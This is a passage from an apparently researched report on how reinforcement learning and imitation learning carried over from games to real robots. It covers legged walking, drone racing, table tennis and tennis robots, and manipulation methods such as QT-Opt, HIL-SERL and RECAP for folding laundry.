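By 2025 companies were using the same approach for humanoids. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the robot maker Figure, describes simulating thousands of copies of its Figure 02 robot, each with different physical properties, to gather years of experience in a few hours. The reward included a bonus for resembling recorded human walking, because a policy rewarded only for moving efficiently may not walk like a human. On the real robot, a fast control loop corrects errors in the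 motors' torque.

Figure showed ten robots walking with the same network, without adjusting it for each robot. This suggests that randomisation can cover small differences between robots of the same model. Similar differences had been enough to spoil Atari policies on a second joystick robot. But the company doesn't report how often its robots fell or failed in other ways, so its account is weak evidence of how reliably they walk.

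Research in 2026 has moved on to harder movements. *Push the Limit* (2026) deals with sprinting and sharp cornering on a full-size humanoid, and *Humanoid Rickshaw Pulling* (2026) tests one policy on a real robot with several loads. Researchers are also still working on the reality gap. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) disturbs the simulated joint torques to try to close it.

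### Why walking suited simulation

A robot can walk using only joint sensors and a balance sensor, which are durable and fairly easy to simulate. Controlling the hand also required cameras or a motion-capture system to track the position of an object that the fingers often hid.

Walking also provides frequent rewards, because a program can measure at every step how closely the robot follows its command. The contacts are simple enough to simulate quickly, since most are between four feet and the ground. Hwangbo's simulator could calculate about 900,000 time steps a second. Contact with household objects is much harder to simulate because they have many shapes and materials. The simulated ground did not have to match real ground exactly, probably because a foot sinking into mud produces joint readings similar to those from the slips and uneven ground in training.

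Someone still had to design the rewards. Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that a person who understood both the task and reinforcement learning needed about two days to do this for walking. Getting up took about a week, mainly because it was hard to express in numbers that the robot should avoid violent impacts and protect its fragile parts. The robot moved unnaturally if the penalties for effort were too low and learned to stand still if they were too high, so the researchers started with low penalties and raised them during training. Rudin's policies sometimes dragged a leg until the team adjusted the reward weights. Designing rewards is much more work than reading a score from an Atari game, but engineers had typically spent months designing a conventional controller for each new movement.

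### Rankings that changed on the robot

In these projects, the method that worked best on a simulated robot was not always the best on the real one. None of the projects compared the same methods on games and on robots, so they don't show whether the best method for games is also the best for robots.

Akkaya's team trained two block-turning policies for the same length of time, one with manually set randomisation ranges and one with automatic randomisation. In simulation the first did slightly better, averaging 42.5 targets against 40.5. On the real robot hand, the first averaged 2.7 and the second 13.3. The simulated test used the manually set ranges, which favoured the first policy, but a researcher without a robot would still have chosen the policy that did worse on the real hand.

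Seemingly minor design choices can have the same effect. In Dactyl's plain simulator, networks with and without memory learned equally well, and memory helped only in the randomised simulator and on the real hand. Hwangbo's team found that changing the mathematical function inside the policy network's units could make little difference in simulation but a large one on the robot. They suspect that functions with no upper limit can produce extreme commands when the robot is in a position it never encountered in training.

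## Why can robots now compete with people at some sports?

Sports share several of the conditions that helped programs learn games. The rules stay fixed, the field has marked edges, and every point or race ends in a clear result. But the ball keeps moving while the policy computes, and nobody can write an exact simulator of air, racket rubber or a human opponent. Even so, robots have beaten champion pilots at drone racing and professional players at table tennis, and humanoids now play simple forms of tennis, table tennis and soccer.

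### Drone racing

In drone racing, each human pilot flies a small four-propeller drone through a course of gates while watching video from its onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions. The 75-metre course had seven gates, and the first drone to finish three laps won.

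Swift carries a camera and a motion sensor. One network finds the corners of the gates in the picture, and software combines their positions with a map of the track to estimate where the drone is and how fast it is moving. A small policy network uses this estimate, the position of the next gate and its own previous command to set the thrust and turning rates, which a human pilot also controls.

The researchers trained the policy with PPO on 100 simulated drones at once. It took 100 million steps, or 50 minutes on one workstation. Most of the reward came from progress towards the next gate:

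progress reward = λ × (d_{t−1} − d_t)

Here d is the distance to the centre of the gate and λ is a fixed weight. The policy also earned reward for keeping the gate in view and flying smoothly, and lost 5 for crashing.

A policy trained only in this simulator flies poorly on a real drone, because the air acts on the drone in ways the simulator leaves out and because blurred pictures make the position estimate drift. To measure both errors, Kaufmann and colleagues flew the policy around the real track for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. They compared the recording with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own estimates, added the differences to the simulator, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

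To correct its prediction of the drone's movement, the simulator finds the five recorded moments most like the present one and averages their errors. Suppose it predicts an acceleration of 30 metres per second squared, and in the five similar moments the real drone fell short of the simulator's predictions by 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The average shortfall is 1.0, so the simulator uses 29 instead. The errors in the position estimate are more random, so the program draws a new plausible set of them each time.

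Swift's policy could complete a lap in a simulated test with realistic aerodynamics and noisy position estimates. A policy trained with domain randomisation instead of flight data could not, and neither could a conventional controller following a precomputed path. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair because only Swift had flight data. When they gave every method the recorded position errors, the others improved, but only Swift finished the track reliably.

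| Opponent | Title | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift also flew the fastest race, by half a second. In eight of its ten losses, it hit a gate or the other drone. It had no information about its opponent, so it flew as fast as it could even with a clear lead, when a person would slow down to avoid a crash. It responded in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot, although its camera took only a quarter as many pictures per second as the human pilots' cameras. Swift had no training in recovering from a crash, and a change in the lighting could make it fail.

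Kaufmann's team had organised those races and recorded its data on the same track, but in April 2025 an autonomous drone beat people at an event run by others, the A2RL Drone Championship in Abu Dhabi. Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship* reports that a team from Delft University of Technology beat 13 other AI teams and then won a knockout tournament against human finalists, at speeds of up to 95.8 kilometres an hour. *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, by the winning laboratory, MAVLab, says that the organisers designed the drone, which had a single forward-looking camera, and that the losers included three former world champions. The Delft team won three of the four race formats, but MEA Tech Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World's Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race* (2025) lists a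 different winner for the race between several autonomous drones.

### DeepMind's amateur

Unlike Swift, which could ignore its opponent, a table-tennis player has to respond to whatever the opponent hits. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), by D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the first learning robot to play full games against people it had not played before. The robot was a commercial arm on two rails, with 17 small networks each trained for one skill, such as a fast backhand or the return of a spinning serve. A separate controller picked a network for each ball.

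D'Ambrosio and colleagues needed to decide which balls their robot should practise returning. An earlier project had chosen the position, speed and spin of each simulated ball separately, which produced many shots that nobody plays. They instead recorded 40 minutes of human play and 480 balls from a throwing machine, and trained the robot in simulation to return those. Then they let people play against it, added the new shots to the recordings, and trained it again. Over three months, they ran seven such cycles with more than 50 opponents, increasing the number of recorded rally balls from 2,600 to 14,200.

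The team chose an evolutionary method because PPO and SAC both produced jerky movements. This method tries many small random changes to a network's weights and moves the weights in the direction that scored best. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, suited Swift but was not the best choice for this robot.

The robot won 13 of its 29 matches. It beat every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players, and lost to everyone more advanced. Under modified rules, the human always served, because the robot couldn't, and nobody could win a point directly from the serve. The robot's most-used rally skill landed 70% of returns in simulation but only 41% in the matches, partly because opponents sent harder balls.

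Skilled amateurs also found the robot's main weakness within three games. It returned only half of the balls hit with some underspin (backward spin) and almost none of those hit with a lot. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments on the later games were significantly more likely to have won. Exposing KataGo's weakness at Go, by contrast, had taken a specially trained program.

### Ace

Sony AI began working on table tennis in 2020. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, describes its robot, Ace. Sony AI's own account, *Inside Project Ace* (2026), attributes the result to a combination of sensing, learning and hardware rather than to any one of them.

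DeepMind's robot struggled most with spin, which Ace measures directly. Nine ordinary cameras locate the ball to within millimetres 200 times a second. Three further sensors, whose pixels respond only when something changes, measure its spin up to 700 times a second. The whole system responds in 20.2 milliseconds, compared with roughly 230 for an elite player. Huxiu's *从打球机器人，看Physical AI 的路线之争* (2026), a Chinese comparison of ball-playing robots, notes that a ball in high-level play can travel at more than 20 metres a second. At 20 metres a second, the ball moves 40 centimetres before Ace responds and 4.6 metres, well over the length of the table, before an elite player does. People therefore have to predict the shot from their opponent's movements.

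Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation, by model-free reinforcement learning, and used them on the real robot without further training. As with OpenAI's robot hand, only the critic received exact data from the simulator. Sony AI had used such a critic in GT Sophy, its agent for the racing video game Gran Turismo, but Peter Dürr, the lead engineer, had not believed it would work on a physical machine. Swift had also used such a critic, so this is one of the better-supported cases of a training method that works both in games and on robots.

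Huxiu points out that "model-free" describes only how the policy learns. People still supplied equations for the ball's flight, its bounce and its contact with the racket, and these had to be accurate. Sony's engineers discovered only after Ace played stronger opponents that their physics model slowed very fast balls too much. Ace's serves came from a search program, not reinforcement learning. The program tried many serving motions in simulation to find fast serves with heavy spin, and the team tested the best on the robot.

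In April 2025, Sony's table tennis robot Ace played seven opponents under international rules, with licensed umpires. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, winning one game across the two. That December, Ace won one of two matches against professionals.

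Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes how the team then changed the robot. They replaced a set of networks with one larger network that could aim left, right or to the middle with any of three kinds of spin. They retrained it on shots from the earlier matches and from practice against professionals, and rewarded it for getting into position early. They also corrected the physics models, cut more than four kilograms from the robot, fitted stronger motors and made ball detection 1.5 milliseconds faster.

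By the company's account, Ace then won 17 of 24 best-of-three matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches | Won by Ace | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Shiomi, two sessions | 32 (women) | 6 | 5 | No |
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 3 | 3 | No |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 3 | 1 | Yes |
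| Okano | 179 (men) | 2 | 2 | No |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 3 | 0 | No |

Ace beat Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, twice, 11–6, 11–3 and then 11–3, 11–7. Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th among women at the time, won one game in three matches against it. Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women but only 4 of 10 against men. Hirano likewise thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power might break through its defence. The professionals also produced much more spin than Ace could.

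These results put Ace at professional level, but they don't show how it would do against opponents who had studied it. All eight professionals were meeting it for the first time, and opponents of DeepMind's robot had needed a game or two to find its weaknesses. Shiomi is the only one listed with a second session, three weeks after her first, and she lost both matches. Two of Ace's advantages might shrink as opponents practise against it. Hirano said she couldn't read the robot's state of mind as she would a person's, and that it moved into place so early that she couldn't tell where the ball would go.

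| | DeepMind's robot (2024) | Ace (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Commercial arm on rails | Custom-built arm |
| Ball tracking | 125 times a second | 200 times a second |
| Spin | Guessed from the server's paddle, for serves | Measured throughout the rally |
| Rally skills | 13 networks of about 10,000 weights | One network of about 4.5 million |
| Serving | Human only | Both players |
| Level | Intermediate amateur | Professional |

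Dürr attributes the difference to earlier projects using good cameras and ready-made robots but doing little to optimise either. This is plausible, but no one has run Ace's policy on DeepMind's hardware or DeepMind's policy on Ace's, so we don't know how much better learning contributed. Much of Ace's advantage may come from its reaction time, as with the simple programs that beat people at shooting games. A program that reads the game's memory can easily react fast, but Sony had to work for years on cameras, motors and physics to give Ace fast reactions.

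### Humanoids at the net

A humanoid playing tennis has to run to the ball and stay upright as well as hit it. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced LATENT, a system that plays tennis strokes on the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 motorised joints. Training with PPO alone failed even in simulation, so the researchers gave the system human movements to build on.

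They recorded five amateur players for five hours, performing separate strokes and steps in an area of three metres by five. A network learned to imitate these fragments and to represent each movement as a short code. For any position of the robot's body, it also learned the typical code μ and how widely codes varied around it, σ. A second policy, trained with PPO, then chose codes in order to return balls. Left free, it found jittery combinations of movements that still hit the ball, so Zhang and colleagues restricted its choice:

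code = μ + λσ × tanh(a)

The policy can output any number a, but tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and λ sets how far the code can be from μ, in multiples of σ. If μ is 0.4, σ is 0.1 and λ is 2, the code has to lie between 0.2 and 0.6. The policy controlled the wrist directly because the recordings of wrist movements were too imprecise.

On a real court, the robot returned 91% of balls on its forehand and 78% on its backhand during 20 rallies with people. When Zhang and colleagues trained it without varying the ball's physics, these figures fell to 17% and 25%. The robot was much less accurate than in simulation, missing its targets by more than three metres on average, so they counted any ball that landed in court as a return. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot and the ball, which was covered in reflective tape. Zhang and colleagues point out that returning balls differs from playing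 a match.

Cameras outside the robot were also essential at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, where table tennis was a new event. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the robots relied on ten motion-capture cameras to follow the game, eight overhead and two near the net. Twelve teams programmed the same full-size humanoid, and a joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence beat the University of Hong Kong 2–0 in the final. According to Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, the Hong Kong team had designed its system around cameras on the robot but connected it to motion capture for the competition. The matches were between robots, so the results don't show how the teams' systems compare with people.

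### What self-play adds

Self-play has played a smaller part in physical sports than in Go and Dota. Swift raced alone in its simulator, and DeepMind's robot practised on balls that people had hit. Michael Spranger, Sony AI's president, says Ace plays against itself to improve, but the company also had to keep collecting shots from stronger human players. A copy of a Go program can play any move a human could, but a simulated table-tennis robot can produce only the shots that its body and simulator allow, which probably leaves out much of what a professional does with spin.

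In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured what self-play contributed to a G1 robot that plays table tennis. They first trained it on preset balls, then compared equal amounts of further training on more preset balls and in rallies between two simulated robots. The rallies produced more accurate shots and more legal returns.

Then they froze the policy that controlled the robot's movements and used self-play to train a separate one that only chose where to aim. In simulation, the aiming policy won 73% of points against a rule that always aimed as far from the opponent as possible, though both sides moved equally well. The real robot beat one recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. It relied on external tracking of the ball and the person. Its model of the ball ignored spin, so a better player would probably have beaten it easily.

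*Physical Self-Play* (2026), from the American robotics company Skild AI, reports that a model learned soccer by playing recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years, with scoring as its only objective, and then played on a real humanoid robot. The company says the model learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle without separate rewards for those skills.

Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) adds that the model first practised dribbling and kicking in drills, each with its own reward and a human movement to follow, so the single objective applies only to the last stage. Skild has published no match scores or success rates. A video of a robot playing soccer shows that the policy runs on the hardware, but not how well it plays or whether it has the kind of weakness that self-play left in KataGo.

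### How much do sports count?

These successes are strong evidence that methods from games can control real machines at speed. PPO trained a champion drone, and deep reinforcement learning in simulation trained a table-tennis robot that beats professionals. Both tasks consist largely of perception and movement, which Brooks and Moravec considered the hard part of intelligence. Neither policy came from a game, so only the training method carried over.

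The engineers had to supply a good deal that a game provides by itself.

| Robot | How it locates itself or the ball | Human data used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Swift | Onboard camera and motion sensor, with a map of the track | None |
| DeepMind's robot | Cameras, plus motion capture of the opponent's paddle | Shots from human play |
| Ace | Twelve cameras and spin sensors | Shots from its matches |
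| LATENT | Motion capture | Five hours of strokes and steps |

In every case, people also wrote the physics of the ball or the drone into the simulator. Huxiu considers this a sensible division of labour. Equations for gravity and bounce are reliable and take little effort, but it is hard to write down how 29 joints should move in a forehand, so learning is worthwhile there. On this view, supplying the physics is not a failure of learning, just as giving AlphaZero the rules of Go was not.

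But the approach depends on features of the sport. Table-tennis balls have a standard size and weight, so the same equations apply in every match. Contact is also brief. A tennis racket touches the ball for a few milliseconds, and a racing drone should avoid contact entirely. Between contacts, a simulator can reproduce the ball's motion well. Each point starts afresh, so a mistake loses only that point, and the rules define success exactly.

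Ping Luo, who leads the Hong Kong team, sees the table "simply as a work surface" and argues that robots able to act on it at such speed could later sort or clean, where objects move far more slowly. Slower objects give a robot more time to see and correct its errors, but Sony and the drone teams could already solve the problem of speed with faster sensors and better equations. A robot that clears a table has to hold objects of unknown weight and shape for seconds at a time, and nobody tells it whether it has finished.

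## Why has manipulation been harder than games and locomotion?

Manipulation means deliberately moving or reshaping objects, usually with a hand or gripper. Unlike drone racing or tennis, it requires long contact with many kinds of objects. Laundry, for example, involves nearly every difficulty this creates. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University writes in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that no robot can yet reliably do the whole job, from carrying the basket to the machine through sorting, drying, folding and ironing.

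### One shirt

Suppose a robot has to take a shirt from a basket and fold it. The shirt may be inside out, with one sleeve under a towel. A short list of numbers can describe a chessboard or the joint angles of a walking robot, but not a crumpled shirt. The camera also shows only the top of the pile, so most of the shirt's surface is hidden.

When a gripper lifts one corner of a shirt, a simulator has to predict how the rest will move. Goldberg (2025) explains in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* that simulators are unreliable for manipulation because the points of contact keep changing, materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic variations in the surfaces. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A walking robot can often correct an error that small with its next step.

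When fabric starts to slip, people feel it and adjust their grip almost automatically. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks describes an experiment at Umeå University in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand. The human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. By Brooks's account, no laboratory has yet built the touch sensing that a robot would need for such a task.

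Unlike a game, folding a shirt has no built-in score. Somebody has to decide whether a crooked collar counts as a failure, and the robot gets the result only after minutes of work. The next garment may be a pair of jeans, and the next home will have a different table. Domain randomisation can cover a range of frictions and masses, but nobody can list all the ways in which clothes and rooms differ.

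### Seven arms and a bin

Google researchers began with a much simpler task, picking up any object from a bin. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used seven robot arms, each with a two-finger gripper and one camera. The robot earned a reward of 1 if it ended an attempt holding an object above a certain height, and lost 0.05 for each step it took. It then dropped the object back into the bin, and software checked the camera images to confirm the grasp, so nobody had to score the attempt or reset the bin between attempts. People swapped the objects every four hours during the working day and left the robots alone at night and on weekends.

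QT-Opt adapts Q-learning, the method behind DQN, to a robot arm, which can move in too many ways to list. Its network estimates the value of any given movement. To choose a movement, the program draws 64 at random and keeps the six with the highest estimated values. It then draws 64 more that resemble those six and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

An arm that moved at random would rarely pick anything up, so a hand-written program collected the first data, succeeding in 15% to 30% of its attempts. The learned policy took over once it succeeded in 50% of its attempts. Over four months, the arms made 580,000 attempts, which took about 800 robot-hours.

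A policy trained only on these recordings succeeded in 87% of its attempts with unfamiliar objects. Another 28,000 attempts, made while the policy was learning, raised this to 96%. An earlier method achieved 78%. The policy learned to try again when an object slipped, and once knocked over a ketchup bottle to get a better grip. It did worse when it had to empty a full bin, with 76% success over 30 attempts, because the last objects were often small and stuck in a corner.

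Kalashnikov and colleagues also found that the design choices that worked best in simulation worked best on the real arms. On the arms, the small penalty for each step raised success from 53% to 63%, while reducing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.7 lowered it to 28%. OpenAI had found with its robot hand that the better policy in simulation can be the worse one on a robot, so rankings in simulation evidently hold on real robots in some cases but not in others.

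Few household tasks are as easy to check as grasping. A robot can test whether it is holding an object by lifting it, but it has no equally simple test for whether a shirt is well folded.

### A person at the controls

Learning takes much less time if a person helps. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIL-SERL, which trains a robot on one task in three stages:

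1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. A network learns to tell them apart and supplies the reward.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck. These corrections become rarer as the policy improves.

Half of the data in each update comes from the operator and half from the robot's own practice. The algorithm estimates how valuable the operator's actions were, so it can also find better ones. HIL-SERL uses DQN's learning rule for opening and closing the gripper. Each gripper can open, close or stay as it is, so two grippers have nine combinations, fewer than Atari's eighteen commands.

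Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL's results with those of policies that only imitated people. For most tasks, those policies had the same number of practice runs as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. For the last two tasks in the table, they had only demonstrations, but more of them than HIL-SERL had.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
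| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel, two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt, two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials. Across all tasks, HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds on average, and the policies trained by imitation took 9.6. Discounting explains much of this difference because it rewards finishing sooner, whereas imitation does not train a policy to work faster than the person it copies.

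The robot needed the operator's help. In tests on three tasks, it never succeeded without demonstrations or corrections. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped the object every time, but succeeded 48% of the time with the memory card and never with the dashboard panel.

These results show that a robot can learn precise manipulation in hours. But each policy performs one task at one workbench, and a new task needs a new reward network, new demonstrations and another operator session. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a later method tested on five tasks, including handling deformable objects, still starts with 20 demonstrations and relies on human corrections.

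### Copying first

Imitation learning became popular because it avoids having to define a reward and find a successful action by chance, which are two of the hardest parts of reinforcement learning. A person operates the robot remotely while software records the camera images and the motor commands. A network then learns to predict the commands from the images. Researchers can train one network on recordings of many tasks, and even from different robots. The Open X-Embodiment project has gathered more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot.

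Many of these policies are now *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which start as models already trained on images and text, so they can recognise a sleeve before they have controlled a robot. The company Physical Intelligence built its π0.6 model on Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion parameters (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*). π0.6 receives camera images, the positions of the joints and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first outputs the next step as text, such as picking up the cup. A smaller network then produces a short sequence of movements at 50 commands a second.

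The smaller network uses *flow matching*. In training, software mixes recorded movements with random noise, and the network learns to remove the noise. To generate a movement, the network starts from pure noise and gradually turns it into a plausible movement. This suits tasks that people do in several ways. If half the operators fold the left sleeve first and half the right, a network that predicted the average movement would reach for the middle of the shirt.

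When a robot learns by imitation, a small mistake leaves the shirt in a position that rarely occurs in the demonstrations, so the next prediction is worse and the errors grow. Corrections from an operator help with large mistakes, but Amin and colleagues point out that taking over is disruptive and that even experts can't reliably improve subtle qualities such as speed.

Reinforcement learning can correct these faults because the robot practises on its own mistakes. Imitation gives the robot a starting policy that already succeeds often enough to earn rewards. AlphaGo and AlphaStar learned in the same order, first from human games and then by playing.

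### Practice after imitation

Physical Intelligence's method for this second stage is called RECAP. The robot attempts a task many times, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. The reward is the same for every task:

- 0 at the end of a successful attempt
- a large negative number at the end of a failed one
- −1 at every other step

A second network, the value function V, learns to predict the return from the camera images. For an attempt that is going well, this is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a movement that lasts N steps is then

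A = (sum of the next N rewards) + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take another 100 steps, so V is −100. If the robot makes a ten-step movement and the network then predicts that 80 steps remain, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, which means the movement saved ten steps. If the sleeve slips during the movement and the new prediction is 115, the advantage is −10 − 115 + 100 = −25.

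RECAP adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. It labels every human correction as positive. The model learns to imitate all the recorded movements, good and bad, along with their labels. In use, the resulting model, π∗0.6, always receives "Advantage: positive" in its input, so it produces the kind of movement that went better than expected.

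Amin and colleagues also tried PPO, which had trained the Dota 2 agent and many walking robots. With the same data, the policy trained with PPO completed far fewer folds per hour than the one trained with RECAP. PPO works best with fresh data, but here it had to learn from recordings, so the result doesn't show that PPO is worse in general.

The company tested RECAP on three kinds of work:

- **T-shirts and shorts.** Four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without corrections. Success rose above 90% after the first round, and the number of garments folded per hour rose by about half over both. If each attempt had taken the full 200 seconds allowed, this practice would have lasted about 33 robot-hours.
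- **Cardboard boxes.** Each round had 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Output fell after the first round but doubled after the second. The final policy folded and labelled about 90% of boxes within ten minutes.
- **Varied laundry and espresso.** Practice more than doubled output and roughly halved the failures. The laundry included 11 kinds of garment, and the researchers measured success on one of the hardest, a button-up shirt. This was the only task on which the final success rate was below 90%.

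In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. The company also ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso, and for more than two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home.

RECAP avoids having to simulate cloth by having the robot practise on real cloth. It handles variety by starting from a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. But people still have to judge the folds and reset the task, and for some tasks they also correct the robot. Exploration remains limited because the robot mostly tries small variations on what it already does.

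### Results in 2026

Researchers have since tried to make practice faster or less dependent on people. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) uses feedback from a world model to improve a policy first trained by imitation.

| Real-robot task | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22% | 68% |
| Duck | 95% | 100% |
| Push-T | 23% | 49% |
| Cup | 33% | 83% |
| Average | 43% | 75% |

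Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 model averaged 61% on the same tasks. The gains are large, but a robot that fails one attempt in four would need constant supervision in a home.

Large models also bring back the problem of delay. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) builds on a system in which a small network edits the movements that a large model proposes, and accounts for the large model's computing time during training.

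Other researchers are using more robots. Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026) describes a method in which 96 physical robots learn mainly from one another's successes instead of from human demonstrations. This gives researchers a limited version of what they can easily do with games, which is to run many copies at once.

The most relevant result for laundry comes from the American company Sunday. In the autumn of 2026, it put its robot Memo in 20 homes that were new to it, without further training for any of them. According to company figures reported by 周 (2026) in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, Memo did 121 folding jobs with 1,860 garments over several weeks, needed no remote control for 99.8% of the working time, and had no hardware failures.

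This is good evidence that one policy can work across many rooms and clothes. But the 99.8% measures time without human control, so it doesn't show how many garments Memo folded well. Folding is also only one part of doing laundry.

### Simulations of real rooms

Researchers disagree about what would extend such results to other tasks. Kyle Vedder, a contributor to Physical Intelligence's later model *π0.7* (2026), expects robots to follow the path of language models, which first learned to imitate text and then improved through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026) that imitation alone leaves robots too unreliable, and that people can't keep correcting them on every new task.

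Vedder proposes "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", where "Traditional" means an ordinary physics simulator rather than a learned world model. Engineers would build simulations from real scenes, improve the policy there by reinforcement learning, and return it to the robot. As in a game, the environment could be reset and copied, and failures would do no harm. The approach has already worked for walking.

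Goldberg's objection about contact applies to this plan. Pictures of a kitchen show the shapes of the objects but not how heavy or slippery they are, so a simulation built from them could look right and still behave wrongly. Language models don't have this problem when they practise mathematics, because a program can check the answer exactly.

The results so far support Vedder's view that reinforcement learning should follow imitation, but leave open the prediction that traditional simulators will win. Le Fil Robotique's *Passage à l'échelle de l'apprentissage par renforcement VLA sim-vers-réel* (2026) describes researchers who train VLAs by reinforcement learning in 3D worlds generated by other AI models, then transfer them to real robots. This is close to Vedder's plan, except that the scenes are invented instead of copied from real rooms. RECAP improved its policies on physical robots,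 and *Achieve What You Imagined* used a learned model. Rigid objects such as cups seem a more promising place to start than shirts, because a simulator has much less deformation to predict.

### Does dexterity need touch?

Brooks doubts that more training of the current kind will be enough. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already knew how to record them and prepare them for a computer. Nobody has a comparable way to record and replay touch. He criticises Figure and Tesla for trying to teach humanoids manual skills from videos of people, which leave out most of what the hands feel. He thinks humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from profitable use. Six months earlier, according to Scientific American, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told journalists that robots' remaining problems were only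 a few years from being solved.

RECAP's results count against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. The robot had two-finger grippers, cameras, and measurements of its joints and grippers, but no touch sensors, and it could still fold clothes, assemble boxes and make coffee.

But these tasks may not need much touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says a robot can fold towels and T-shirts with simple pinching movements, a precision of one to three centimetres and a camera to check its grip. Holson has proposed harder tests, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and at least one button fastened, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Passing those tests with cameras alone would be much stronger evidence against Brooks's view than folding more T-shirts.

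Brooks also thinks researchers are training robots to learn the wrong thing. A policy usually maps the latest sensor readings directly to a movement, but he suspects that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. The π0.6 model partly addresses this by writing down its next step before moving, though it can't use touch to adjust that step.

His forecast is harder to test this soon because it is about profitable humanoids. Neither a successful trial in 20 homes nor a pair of arms fixed to a table shows that a humanoid can earn more than it costs.

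### A hundred thousand years of data

Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that learning from large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he questions how soon. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. In August 2025, the largest collection of data from remotely operated robots amounted to about one year. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger and object movements from it.

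The amount of data has since grown quickly. In July 2026, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reported training on more than 100,000 hours of real manipulation, or about 11 years. People collected it with hand-held devices, so the company didn't need a robot for every recording. The model kept improving as the researchers added data, and better results in this first stage of training led to better performance on real robots in unfamiliar places.

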